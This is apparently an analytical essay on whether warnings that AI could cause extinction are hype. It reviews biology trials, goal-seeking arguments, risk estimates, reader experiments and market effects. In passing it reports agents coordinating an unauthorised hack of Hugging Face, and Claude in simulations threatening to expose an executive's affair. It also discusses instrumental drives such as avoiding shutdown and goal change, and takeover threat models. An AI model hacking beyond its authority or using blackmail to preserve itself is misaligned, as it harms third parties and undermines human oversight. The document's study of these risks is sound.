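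The most careful evidence for the critics comes from biology, which matters because in the simplest extinction scenario AI helps an amateur make a weapon. Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but nobody knew whether they would help a beginner in the laboratory, because earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent adjudicators judge the results. Of the novices with a language model, 5.2 per cent completed the laboratory workflow, against 6.6 per cent of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

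With groups of equal size, that is about four people against five. So few finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The trial is still strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot with a high score on a biology test gives every user the skills of a biologist. Users still have to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the physical work themselves.

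The other route to extinction depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence for this from inside the industry is mixed. Anthropic, which has warned about AI systems improving themselves, has found no sustained doubling of its own research speed. A company that wanted only to frighten people would be unlikely to disclose that. Doubling is a demanding threshold, though, and a smaller speedup could still matter if it accumulated.

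Insiders have also made confident predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) adds Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which drug developers greet with blank stares. The physician Vinay Prasad accepts that people who make such forecasts are sincere, but he remembers equally sincere ones from medicine, such as Francis Collins's promise that by 2015 doctors would use a patient's genes to choose the right blood-pressure pill.

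Models have beaten expectations mostly where the whole task is done on a computer and a program can check the answer, as in coding and hacking. They have done worse where someone must handle physical materials or where the work can't be checked quickly. Marcus expects current techniques to keep favouring code and mathematics for this reason. Killing or permanently subduing everyone on Earth would involve a great deal of work that is physical or slow to check.

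### Does a dangerous system need goals?

Warnings about later systems usually assume that those systems will pursue aims of their own. Seymour's essay in Jacobin traces this story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the usual version, a system picks up an unintended goal in training, then acquires other goals that help it achieve the first: staying switched on, preventing changes to its original goal, improving its abilities and gathering resources. Seymour objects that a language model's goals don't cause anything, including further goals.

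The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answer, "That’s between you and your dictionary." Stockfish has no feelings about its queen. It protects the queen because it searches for moves that lead to a win, and keeping its queen makes a win more likely. Protecting the queen is thus a secondary goal in exactly Bostrom's sense, and a procedure that selects actions by their results is enough to produce it, without any inner life.

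Seymour's own comparison, a thermostat, has no such procedure. It switches the heating on and off, and if someone blocks the radiator, it doesn't look for another way to warm the room. The useful question is therefore whether language models look for another way when the first is blocked. Researchers can observe this without settling whether a model wants anything.

Seymour's stronger point is that a language model has no active existence between uses. This would make a long-term scheme difficult for a model running alone. But companies now run models as agents, inside software that saves their notes, feeds the notes back to them and lets them use other programs, so a long task can continue even though each run ends. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reports that in July 2026 a group of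 OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Security staff have to deal with such actions whether or not the agents feel anything. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* remarks that agents cannot feel excitement but can certainly act as though they do.

In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal points out that people who warn of extinction have long said that a machine could kill without malice. Their standard example is an imaginary machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything else, including us, to do so. The Hinternet argues, however, that much of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict makes sense only if machines come to have real intentions, and that whether they do affects what we should expect from them. That is a fair criticism of stories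 in which an AI resents its makers or hides a plan for years, but it has less force against the prediction that a system will use whatever means its training has rewarded.

Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* relays a more technical doubt about how far such training can go, raised by an AI practitioner who writes as "Sam". In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its policy to raise that score. The policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and after tens of millions of trials it can resemble a motive. But a more complicated world requires a larger policy and far more trials to find a good one. According to Sam, deep reinforcement learning has in practice found good policies only in confined settings such as simple video games. If so, the programs with something like motives can't cope with the world outside those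 settings.

Developers have since got around part of this difficulty by applying reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned a great deal from text, so the program no longer has to learn about the world from scratch. It is still uncertain how stable the resulting aims are outside the training tasks, and their stability matters more to the forecast than the definition of "goal".

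### Ten per cent

Many critics object more to the number attached to the danger than to the idea of danger itself. Ball complains that no interviewer asked how Hubinger had arrived at a chance of more than 10 per cent, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". When Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, Prospect recounts, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Josh Marshall, writing in Talking Points Memo, thinks such numbers reflect the habits of venture capital, where investors fund ten fantastic plans in case one succeeds. He says people in the AI companies are assigning probabilities without any framework for doing so, and agrees with Marcus that most of them know little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe starting. Prasad finds it hard to know whether the chance of AI launching nuclear weapons or releasing smallpox is 10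 per cent, 1 per cent or less than a hundred-thousandth of 1 per cent.

Defenders of such figures can reply that a probability need not come from counting. It can express how strongly a person believes something, and people who must decide what to do about an unprecedented danger will act on a judgement like this whether or not they write it down. That is a reasonable defence of giving a number, but it doesn't make the number a measurement. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days for which she gave that figure. We can't do that for human extinction, so we can judge an estimate only by the reasoning behind it and by how well the same person has predicted nearer events. Hubinger's post offered little of either.

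Breaking the estimate into steps shows how uncertain it is. Suppose that extinction within ten years requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that it has aims its developers did not intend, that humans fail to contain it, and that everyone then dies. If each step has a 56 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the total is about 10 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent, and at 30 per cent each, it is less than 1 per cent. Moderate disagreement on every step can therefore produce totals fifty times apart, and there is almost no data to choose between them. The method is also biased, because someone who lists more steps will usually get a smaller answer and may forget that disaster could come by a different route.

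The critics' estimates have the same weakness. Phillips quotes Seymour as saying on X that AI risk is "100 percent bullshit", which is also a probability without a method. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, one of the four a Google vice-president, calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". It compares concern about it with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation should outweigh everything else. The comparison works against someone who wants to reorganise society around a one-in-a-billion risk, but not against Hubinger. A person who faced a 10 per cent chance of death in the next decade would not need infinite stakes to take it seriously, so the argument depends on the probability in dispute.

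### From powerful to lethal

People who give the warnings pay the least attention to the last of those four steps. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written after Coxon's television appearances, supposes for the sake of argument that machines become superintelligent, want to take over and can't be unplugged. Even then, he says, someone has to explain how this would kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but that this is the weakest part of their book.

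To judge whether AI could cause human extinction, Richards and colleagues look at how species have wiped out others by competing for the same resources, hunting them or changing their environment. They argue that AI does none of these at present, because it depends on people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. They think a superintelligence would recognise this and protect us, at least until machines could do all that work. They add that robotics advances much more slowly than software, and that each stage on the way to a fully automated economy would give people a chance to notice and intervene.

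This argument makes extinction by 2030 hard to believe, since nobody expects machines to run every mine and power station by then. It is weaker over a longer period, because companies are trying to automate as much of that work as they can and may go past a checkpoint without stopping. It also assumes a system that values its own survival and plans for it, which Seymour says no language model can do. A system without such foresight could do enormous damage and destroy itself in the process.

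Prasad considers viruses, the weapon people mention most often, and is confident that AI could help make one more deadly or more transmissible. To kill everyone, however, a virus would have to be both and stay so as it spread, while natural selection could favour milder variants that spread more easily. He cites Omicron, which displaced earlier and deadlier forms of the coronavirus. Evolution does not always favour milder variants, and Delta, the variant before Omicron, tended to make people more ill than its predecessors. Even so, his argument shows what it needs to, that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people.

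An AI that could kill very many people, but not everyone, would still be alarming. Marshall, who finds extinction a useless way to think about AI, asks readers to imagine a system that takes over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks its operators out. AISI's results are relevant to how plausible that is, although AISI has not shown that any model can break into a well-defended system. The results have almost no bearing on whether AI could kill the last people alive, because even a very high hacking score wouldn't show that it could complete the other steps required. A warning like Christiano's, that people could permanently lose control of AI, doesn't depend on all of those steps, because it would come true even if everyone survived. But losing control that way would require systems far beyond any that AISI has tested.

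## What do extinction warnings do to the beliefs of people who read them?

Experiments on readers can test the critics' claims that extinction warnings inflate people's opinion of AI and distract them from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments on 10,800 people in all. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

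### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice. Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference between the groups would come from the content and not the writing.

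Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they judged how capable AI was of causing each. In Study 2, they judged how likely each was within ten years and how great its impact would be, and in Study 3 they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the ratings of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

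| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
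| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A difference of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest didn't move. The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and a reported 0.00 means less than 0.005. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, we would expect three or four of 69 tests to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P value allows for this by setting a stricter standard.

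The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. The effect was small, but it appeared in both studies that used the five-point scale and remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The evidence is weaker on the ten-point scale, where the shift was 0.31 points (adjusted P = 0.25). A shift of the same relative size as on the five-point scale would have been about 0.56 points.

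That is only weak evidence of inflation in the critics' sense. For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm described. Hoes and Gilardi later thought the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they separated the two in Study 2. Someone who rates extinction as more likely after reading five headlines about it may have believed the headlines without thinking any better of the product.

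Serazio's joke about work emails holds up only if readers also raise their opinion of AI's useful abilities after learning that it might kill them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate AI's capability to produce benefits, and in Study 2 they also measured the "perceived power of AI". The main text of their article gives no estimate of how the extinction headlines changed either one. Their data are in a public archive, so other researchers can check.

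### Are readers distracted?

In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about the present. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, accepts their finding on distraction but disputes this conclusion. People who rate extinction as less likely than biased decisions aren't necessarily less concerned about it, since biased decisions are already happening. Participants also gave the two kinds of harm roughly equal scores for impact, which is odd because one of them is human extinction. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't show how much worse extinction would be, or perhaps many people didn't seriously imagine it.

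The best evidence of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the threshold, but the result still deserves attention because it is almost the same as one with a P value of 0.049. Study 3 gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it found a rise of 0.11 points. The reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which allows for a fall of up to 0.2 points but not 0.42. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from no change with samples of this size. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a difference between the countries might explain some of the disagreement.

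Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, said in response to the paper that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.

The experiments are a better test of whether extinction warnings make people less concerned about other dangers than of whether they change people's priorities. Ryan Calo argued that attention and money are finite, but a participant using a rating scale can give every danger a high score. Rankings are a better measure of priorities because they make people choose. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low against other public concerns. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in Studies 1 and 2 and write that immediate harms remained people's top priorities after the extinction headlines,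 but the main text gives no figures for the rankings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

The experiments are also limited as tests of both of the critics' claims, because by 2024 the control group had been exposed to extinction warnings for about a year. They therefore measure the effect, within a single session, of five more headlines on people who may have already seen dozens. If the 2023 warnings had already changed what everyone thought of AI, the control group's views would have changed too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

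### Whole articles and an evening at Harvard

A full article can change readers' beliefs more than a headline. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups read different articles explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control group. The frightening article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, although readers found it less credible.

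All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the frightening one increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. Advertising for AI would not be expected to increase support for restricting it, unless the largest companies want regulation, as Andrew Ng believes. The dissertation is unpublished, and Johanna advises caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

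Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, come closer to answering the question that Hoes and Gilardi left open. They mainly wanted to know whether it matters if a text says that an AI system "thinks" and "makes decisions" or describes the same facts in drier language. The wording mattered very little. When they pooled their texts on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. To check whether reading anything would change people's views in one session, they also gave another group a "Doomsday" packet.

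That packet contained excerpts from three published pieces: an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two colleagues, the New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Critics who talk about fear as publicity have company documents like Anthropic's in mind. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 97 readers remained.

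Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change means the data are seven times as probable if the reading changed nothing as they are if it changed something. Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can therefore be evidence that an effect is absent.

The packet made people think worse of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was very strong (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). It also made them less confident that safety testing works (37). Much of the packet was about the risk of humans losing control of AI, but the result was inconclusive on whether it changed beliefs about that risk. For beliefs about whether AI will replace human work, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7. The questions about work included whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers in 10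 to 20 years, so this result is the closest any of these studies comes to testing Serazio's explanation, and it counts against it.

It is fairly weak evidence, though, because the work measure also includes questions about preference, such as whether participants would prefer an AI system to a human doctor. A frightening article could make readers think AI is more competent but also make them want it less, and the two changes would partly cancel out. The results from the separate questions about competence were inconclusive.

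The study also bears on the complaint that extinction warnings make AI companies look less responsible for harm. Participants read short accounts of something going wrong, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. If the packet shifted blame from companies to machines, developers and deployers should have dropped in the ranking. The evidence modestly favoured no change (Bayes factor 3.3). After reading the packet, people did use more human terms when describing a chatbot in their own words. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and they call one of 2.9 weak elsewhere in the same analysis.

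Hou and colleagues compared the doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. For responsibility, loss of control and safety testing, the survey used different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everybody. The change of questions could therefore explain some of the fall in confidence about safety testing. The result on society is more secure because people answered the same question twice, though after reading three grim articles they may have guessed what the researchers expected to find.

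The most striking result comes from the study with the weakest design. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

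The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone harder to persuade.

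The Harvard audience was not typical, because it put the risk at 50 per cent before the speaker began. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent on a similar question, although they were not told to assume, as the Harvard audience was, that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The Harvard survey had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour with a persuasive author may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. It also had no questions about what current AI products can do, so the shift could come entirely from people deciding that a future system would be harder to control.

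### Would anyone pay more?

None of these experiments asked readers to spend or invest money, so the critics' commercial claim rests on argument and on the opinions of people in the business. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes market analysts who think talk of extinction is harmless or even helpful to AI companies, and investors who think it could backfire.

Experiments with other messages suggest that extinction warnings could either attract or deter customers. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes a study in which people saw product descriptions that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence". Products described with those words were less popular, which the researchers attributed to lower emotional trust. Gursoy, a co-author,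 told Fortune (2024) that consumers are anxious partly because they fear AI taking over humanity. If he is right, extinction warnings should reduce the companies' sales, but the experiments varied the label on a product, not what people had read about extinction.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) provide a closer parallel in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI's effect on the environment. The bad news, about the electricity AI uses and the carbon it emits, lowered people's stated intention to use AI in future but had no clear effect on whether they expected to buy a premium chatbot subscription (P = 0.23). The good news was mostly about AI saving energy in buildings, yet it made people more likely to say they would buy a subscription (P = 0.02).

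Brodeur and colleagues infer that consumers lump different AI technologies together. The criti-hype charge depends on a similar spillover, in which readers apply a belief about a future superintelligence to the chatbot on sale today. However, the bad news they studied made AI sound wasteful, whereas an extinction warning makes it sound both dangerous and powerful. An experiment on the commercial claim would have to separate the effect of sounding dangerous from the effect of sounding powerful.

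The experiment would need at least four groups. The first would read an extinction warning from the head of an AI company. The second would read an equally alarming article about a harm that doesn't imply great ability, such as AI's electricity use. The third would read about what the newest models can do, with no mention of danger, and the fourth, the control group, would read about something other than AI. If people who read the extinction warning paid more than the control group but no more than those who read about ability, the warning would be increasing sales by implying that AI is powerful, and the danger would add nothing. If they paid more than both groups, fear itself would be increasing sales. If they paid less than the control group, the warning would be reducing sales. A further group could read the same warning from a scientist with no AI product to sell, to test whether the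 speaker matters.

The researchers should measure payment with real money, since people often say they will buy things and then don't. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) reports a similar laboratory experiment. Participants were willing to pay more for an AI tool's help in detecting machine-written news than for other people's help, although the tool was no more useful.

In a study of extinction warnings, researchers could give each participant $30 and ask the most she would pay for three months of a chatbot subscription. A computer would then draw a price at random, and she would buy at that price if it was no higher than her limit. Because her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, she has no reason to misstate what the subscription is worth to her. To test the claim about investors, researchers could give her a further sum to divide between shares in AI companies,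 a general stock fund and cash, and pay her whatever it was worth six months later.

The experiment should also distinguish inflated beliefs from corrected ones. Before paying, participants could predict which of 20 office tasks a named model would complete, with a bonus for accuracy, and the researchers could then run the model on all 20. Suppose the control group expects the model to complete 8 tasks and readers of the warning expect 12. If it completes 14, the warning has made readers' expectations both higher and more accurate, so any extra sales would not come from hype. If it completes only 6, the warning has inflated their expectations, as the critics claim. The studies above can't distinguish these cases because none of them compares people's beliefs with what the systems can do.

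The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. That is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi had per group in their largest study, and it would cost far more with real payments. Merchant's argument is about corporate managers who fear falling behind, so the sample should also include people who buy software for their firms, who are much harder to recruit than Prolific users.

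## Have the warnings brought companies money?

Critics who think extinction warnings are good for business argue that when the head of an AI company says the technology could kill everyone, investors conclude that it must be extraordinarily powerful. They expect it to earn huge sums, so they pay more for a stake in the company. Managers at other companies, in this account, also conclude that the technology is powerful and buy the product before their competitors do.

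Any step between a warning and a company's gain could fail. People may not infer that a dangerous system is a useful one, and Hou and colleagues' readers didn't become more convinced that AI would replace human work. A powerful technology may earn little for its developer if rivals can copy it cheaply. Investors who have seen a company's accounts may learn nothing about its prospects from a warning. A warning that raises expected sales also makes restrictions and lawsuits more likely, so the company gains only if the extra sales are worth more than those costs.

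### Promises without a date

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how such claims attract capital. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product eventually arrives or fails to. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check it and investment can continue. Vagueness about the technology's purpose also helps, because people with quite different hopes can all invest in a machine that is supposed to do everything, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin has an obvious test and is unlikely to recover if it fails.

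Fear also plays a role in the theory. When a company claims to protect humanity's future, venture capitalists can present a risky investment in it as an ethical duty. But Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what AI leaders have said and written, and doesn't measure whether their statements raised money.

Anthropic's first years fit the theory fairly well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a funding round of $124 million in 2021, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led another of $580 million in 2022. Both men had said publicly that they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, which probably influenced their decision to back a company that promised to take those risks seriously. But they already had these worries, and Anthropic had no product yet for a warning to oversell. The two rounds make up only half of one per cent of the $141.1 billion that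 Anthropic had raised by June 2026, according to the prospectus quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That share understates their importance, though, because without the early money there might have been no company for later investors to fund.

### Which came first?

Critics usually point to the order of events when they link the warnings to the much larger sums invested since then. Serazio notes that the pause letter of March 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared that year.

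However, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and these products could have caused both the investment and the warnings. ChatGPT gained millions of users within weeks, which could have attracted investors, and AI was progressing faster than researchers had expected, which could have prompted their warnings. Investment and warnings would then have risen together even if no investor had read the warnings. Microsoft had also announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, two months before the pause letter.

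A company's market value can rise on the same day as an extinction warning for other reasons. On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the chip maker Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. But six days earlier, Nvidia had forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50% more than analysts expected, and its shares rose by about a quarter the next day.

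Current figures are far larger but no easier to interpret. In July 2023 Vox's headline about Anthropic was *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. On 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Evan Hubinger's warning, the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. It had sold them at $83 each in a record $81.3 billion offering, a price that valued it at around $1.5 trillion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

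We can allow for this growth by comparing the company's value with its revenue. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about $61 billion. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that revenue was then running at $1.4 billion a year, which makes the valuation about 44 times revenue. The offer price of November 2026 was about 22 times revenue, if we multiply the latest quarter's $16.8 billion by four. The ratio therefore halved, though we might expect it to have risen if warnings had persuaded investors to expect much more than the company's sales justified. This isn't decisive, because the ratio usually falls as a young company grows, and it might have fallen further without the warnings.

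The warnings could also have increased revenue by frightening businesses into buying. Brian Merchant correctly predicted in 2023 that OpenAI would come to depend on corporate customers. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that they now provide most of its revenue, up from 30 per cent in earlier periods. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had learned to win this business by helping clients find good uses for AI and earning their trust. He also admitted that OpenAI had struggled early in 2026 to sell its coding agent while Anthropic's was already well known. An executive would be unlikely to credit fear for sales, but a general warning about AI gives a customer no reason to prefer one company's coding agent to another's.

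Anthropic may profit from danger in a different way. It courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways its main selling point. A car maker known for safety likewise benefits when people think about crashes. A reputation for being careful would help Anthropic take customers from its rivals even if nobody overestimated Claude's abilities, but it might not increase total spending on AI.

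### What share prices could show

Economists separate overlapping causes like these with an event study, which measures how a share price moves in the hours or days around a piece of news. A researcher would first list the major extinction warnings and discard any that coincided with a product launch, financial results or a funding announcement. She would then estimate from earlier months how each company's shares normally move with the market. If a chip maker's shares usually move twice as far as the index, and the index falls by 0.7 per cent on the day of a warning, we would expect the shares to fall by 1.4 per cent. If they fall by 3.2 per cent, the remaining 1.8 points may be the effect of the warning. Because any one day's figure could be chance, she would average the results over many warnings. She would also need an index that excludes the big AI companies, since a warning that lowered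 all their share prices would lower an ordinary index too, and the effect would look smaller than it was.

The critics cite rising valuations rather than a study of this kind. Until November 2026, such a study would have had to rely on the shares of related companies, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded.

The market's reaction to Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" shows both the promise and the difficulties of the method. Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. The following Monday, Nvidia fell 3 per cent, AMD 4 per cent and Intel 6 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 per cent. These falls suggest that investors did not treat the essay's talk of danger as a sign of future profits.

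But Amodei had also asked the whole industry to slow down, which would reduce demand for chips whether or not AI is dangerous. And Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank in particular. We therefore can't infer from the fall how investors respond to an extinction warning alone.

IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reports that shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose that day, as some investors reckoned that slower progress would give AI less chance to replace the companies' products. If the essay had mainly convinced investors that AI was more powerful than they had thought, those shares should have fallen. An event study could test other warnings in the same way, because a warning that works as an advertisement for AI should lower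 the share prices of companies that AI threatens.

Hubinger's post of 9 September might be a better test than Amodei's essay, because he was giving his own estimate of the danger, not announcing company policy. Thezvi mentions prediction markets that implied that Anthropic's value fell about 4 per cent after disappointing third-quarter revenue. If similar markets were active in early September, their prices before and after the post would show how traders thought it affected the company's value. For later warnings, researchers can use Anthropic's share price.

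Some large investors clearly don't need the warnings to take an interest in an AI company. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* recounts reports, on the Monday when Nvidia's shares fell, that the company was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, so his company's interest in Anthropic is unlikely to come from a belief that AI could end the world.

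### A failed advertisement?

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues in his newsletter Big Technology that if the warnings were a marketing attempt, they backfired, and he calls them "a massive failure". He grants that saying a product "might kill us all" can make it sound too powerful to do without. But he says Americans already disliked AI, and politicians were using the researchers' statements to demand hearings and pauses in building data centres. This came just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares.

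Kantrowitz's argument is stronger on the warnings' effects than on the companies' motives, because companies often run advertisements that fail. He also needs to show that the warnings caused the damage, and he has the same difficulty as the critics in proving cause. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", linking to a Pew Research Center survey published in June 2026, about three months before Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Axios, Americans were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Anthropic's prospectus lists opposition to data centres as a business risk, but attributes it to pollution, land, water and scarce electricity. The September warnings may have given politicians another reason to act on existing hostility.

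Kantrowitz thought the warnings could hurt both companies' plans to sell shares. But Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. They closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows and Amodei had spoken that day about the danger of losing control of AI. The warnings evidently didn't put off enough buyers to spoil the sale, although nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Anthropic's legal form might also have lowered the price. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less.

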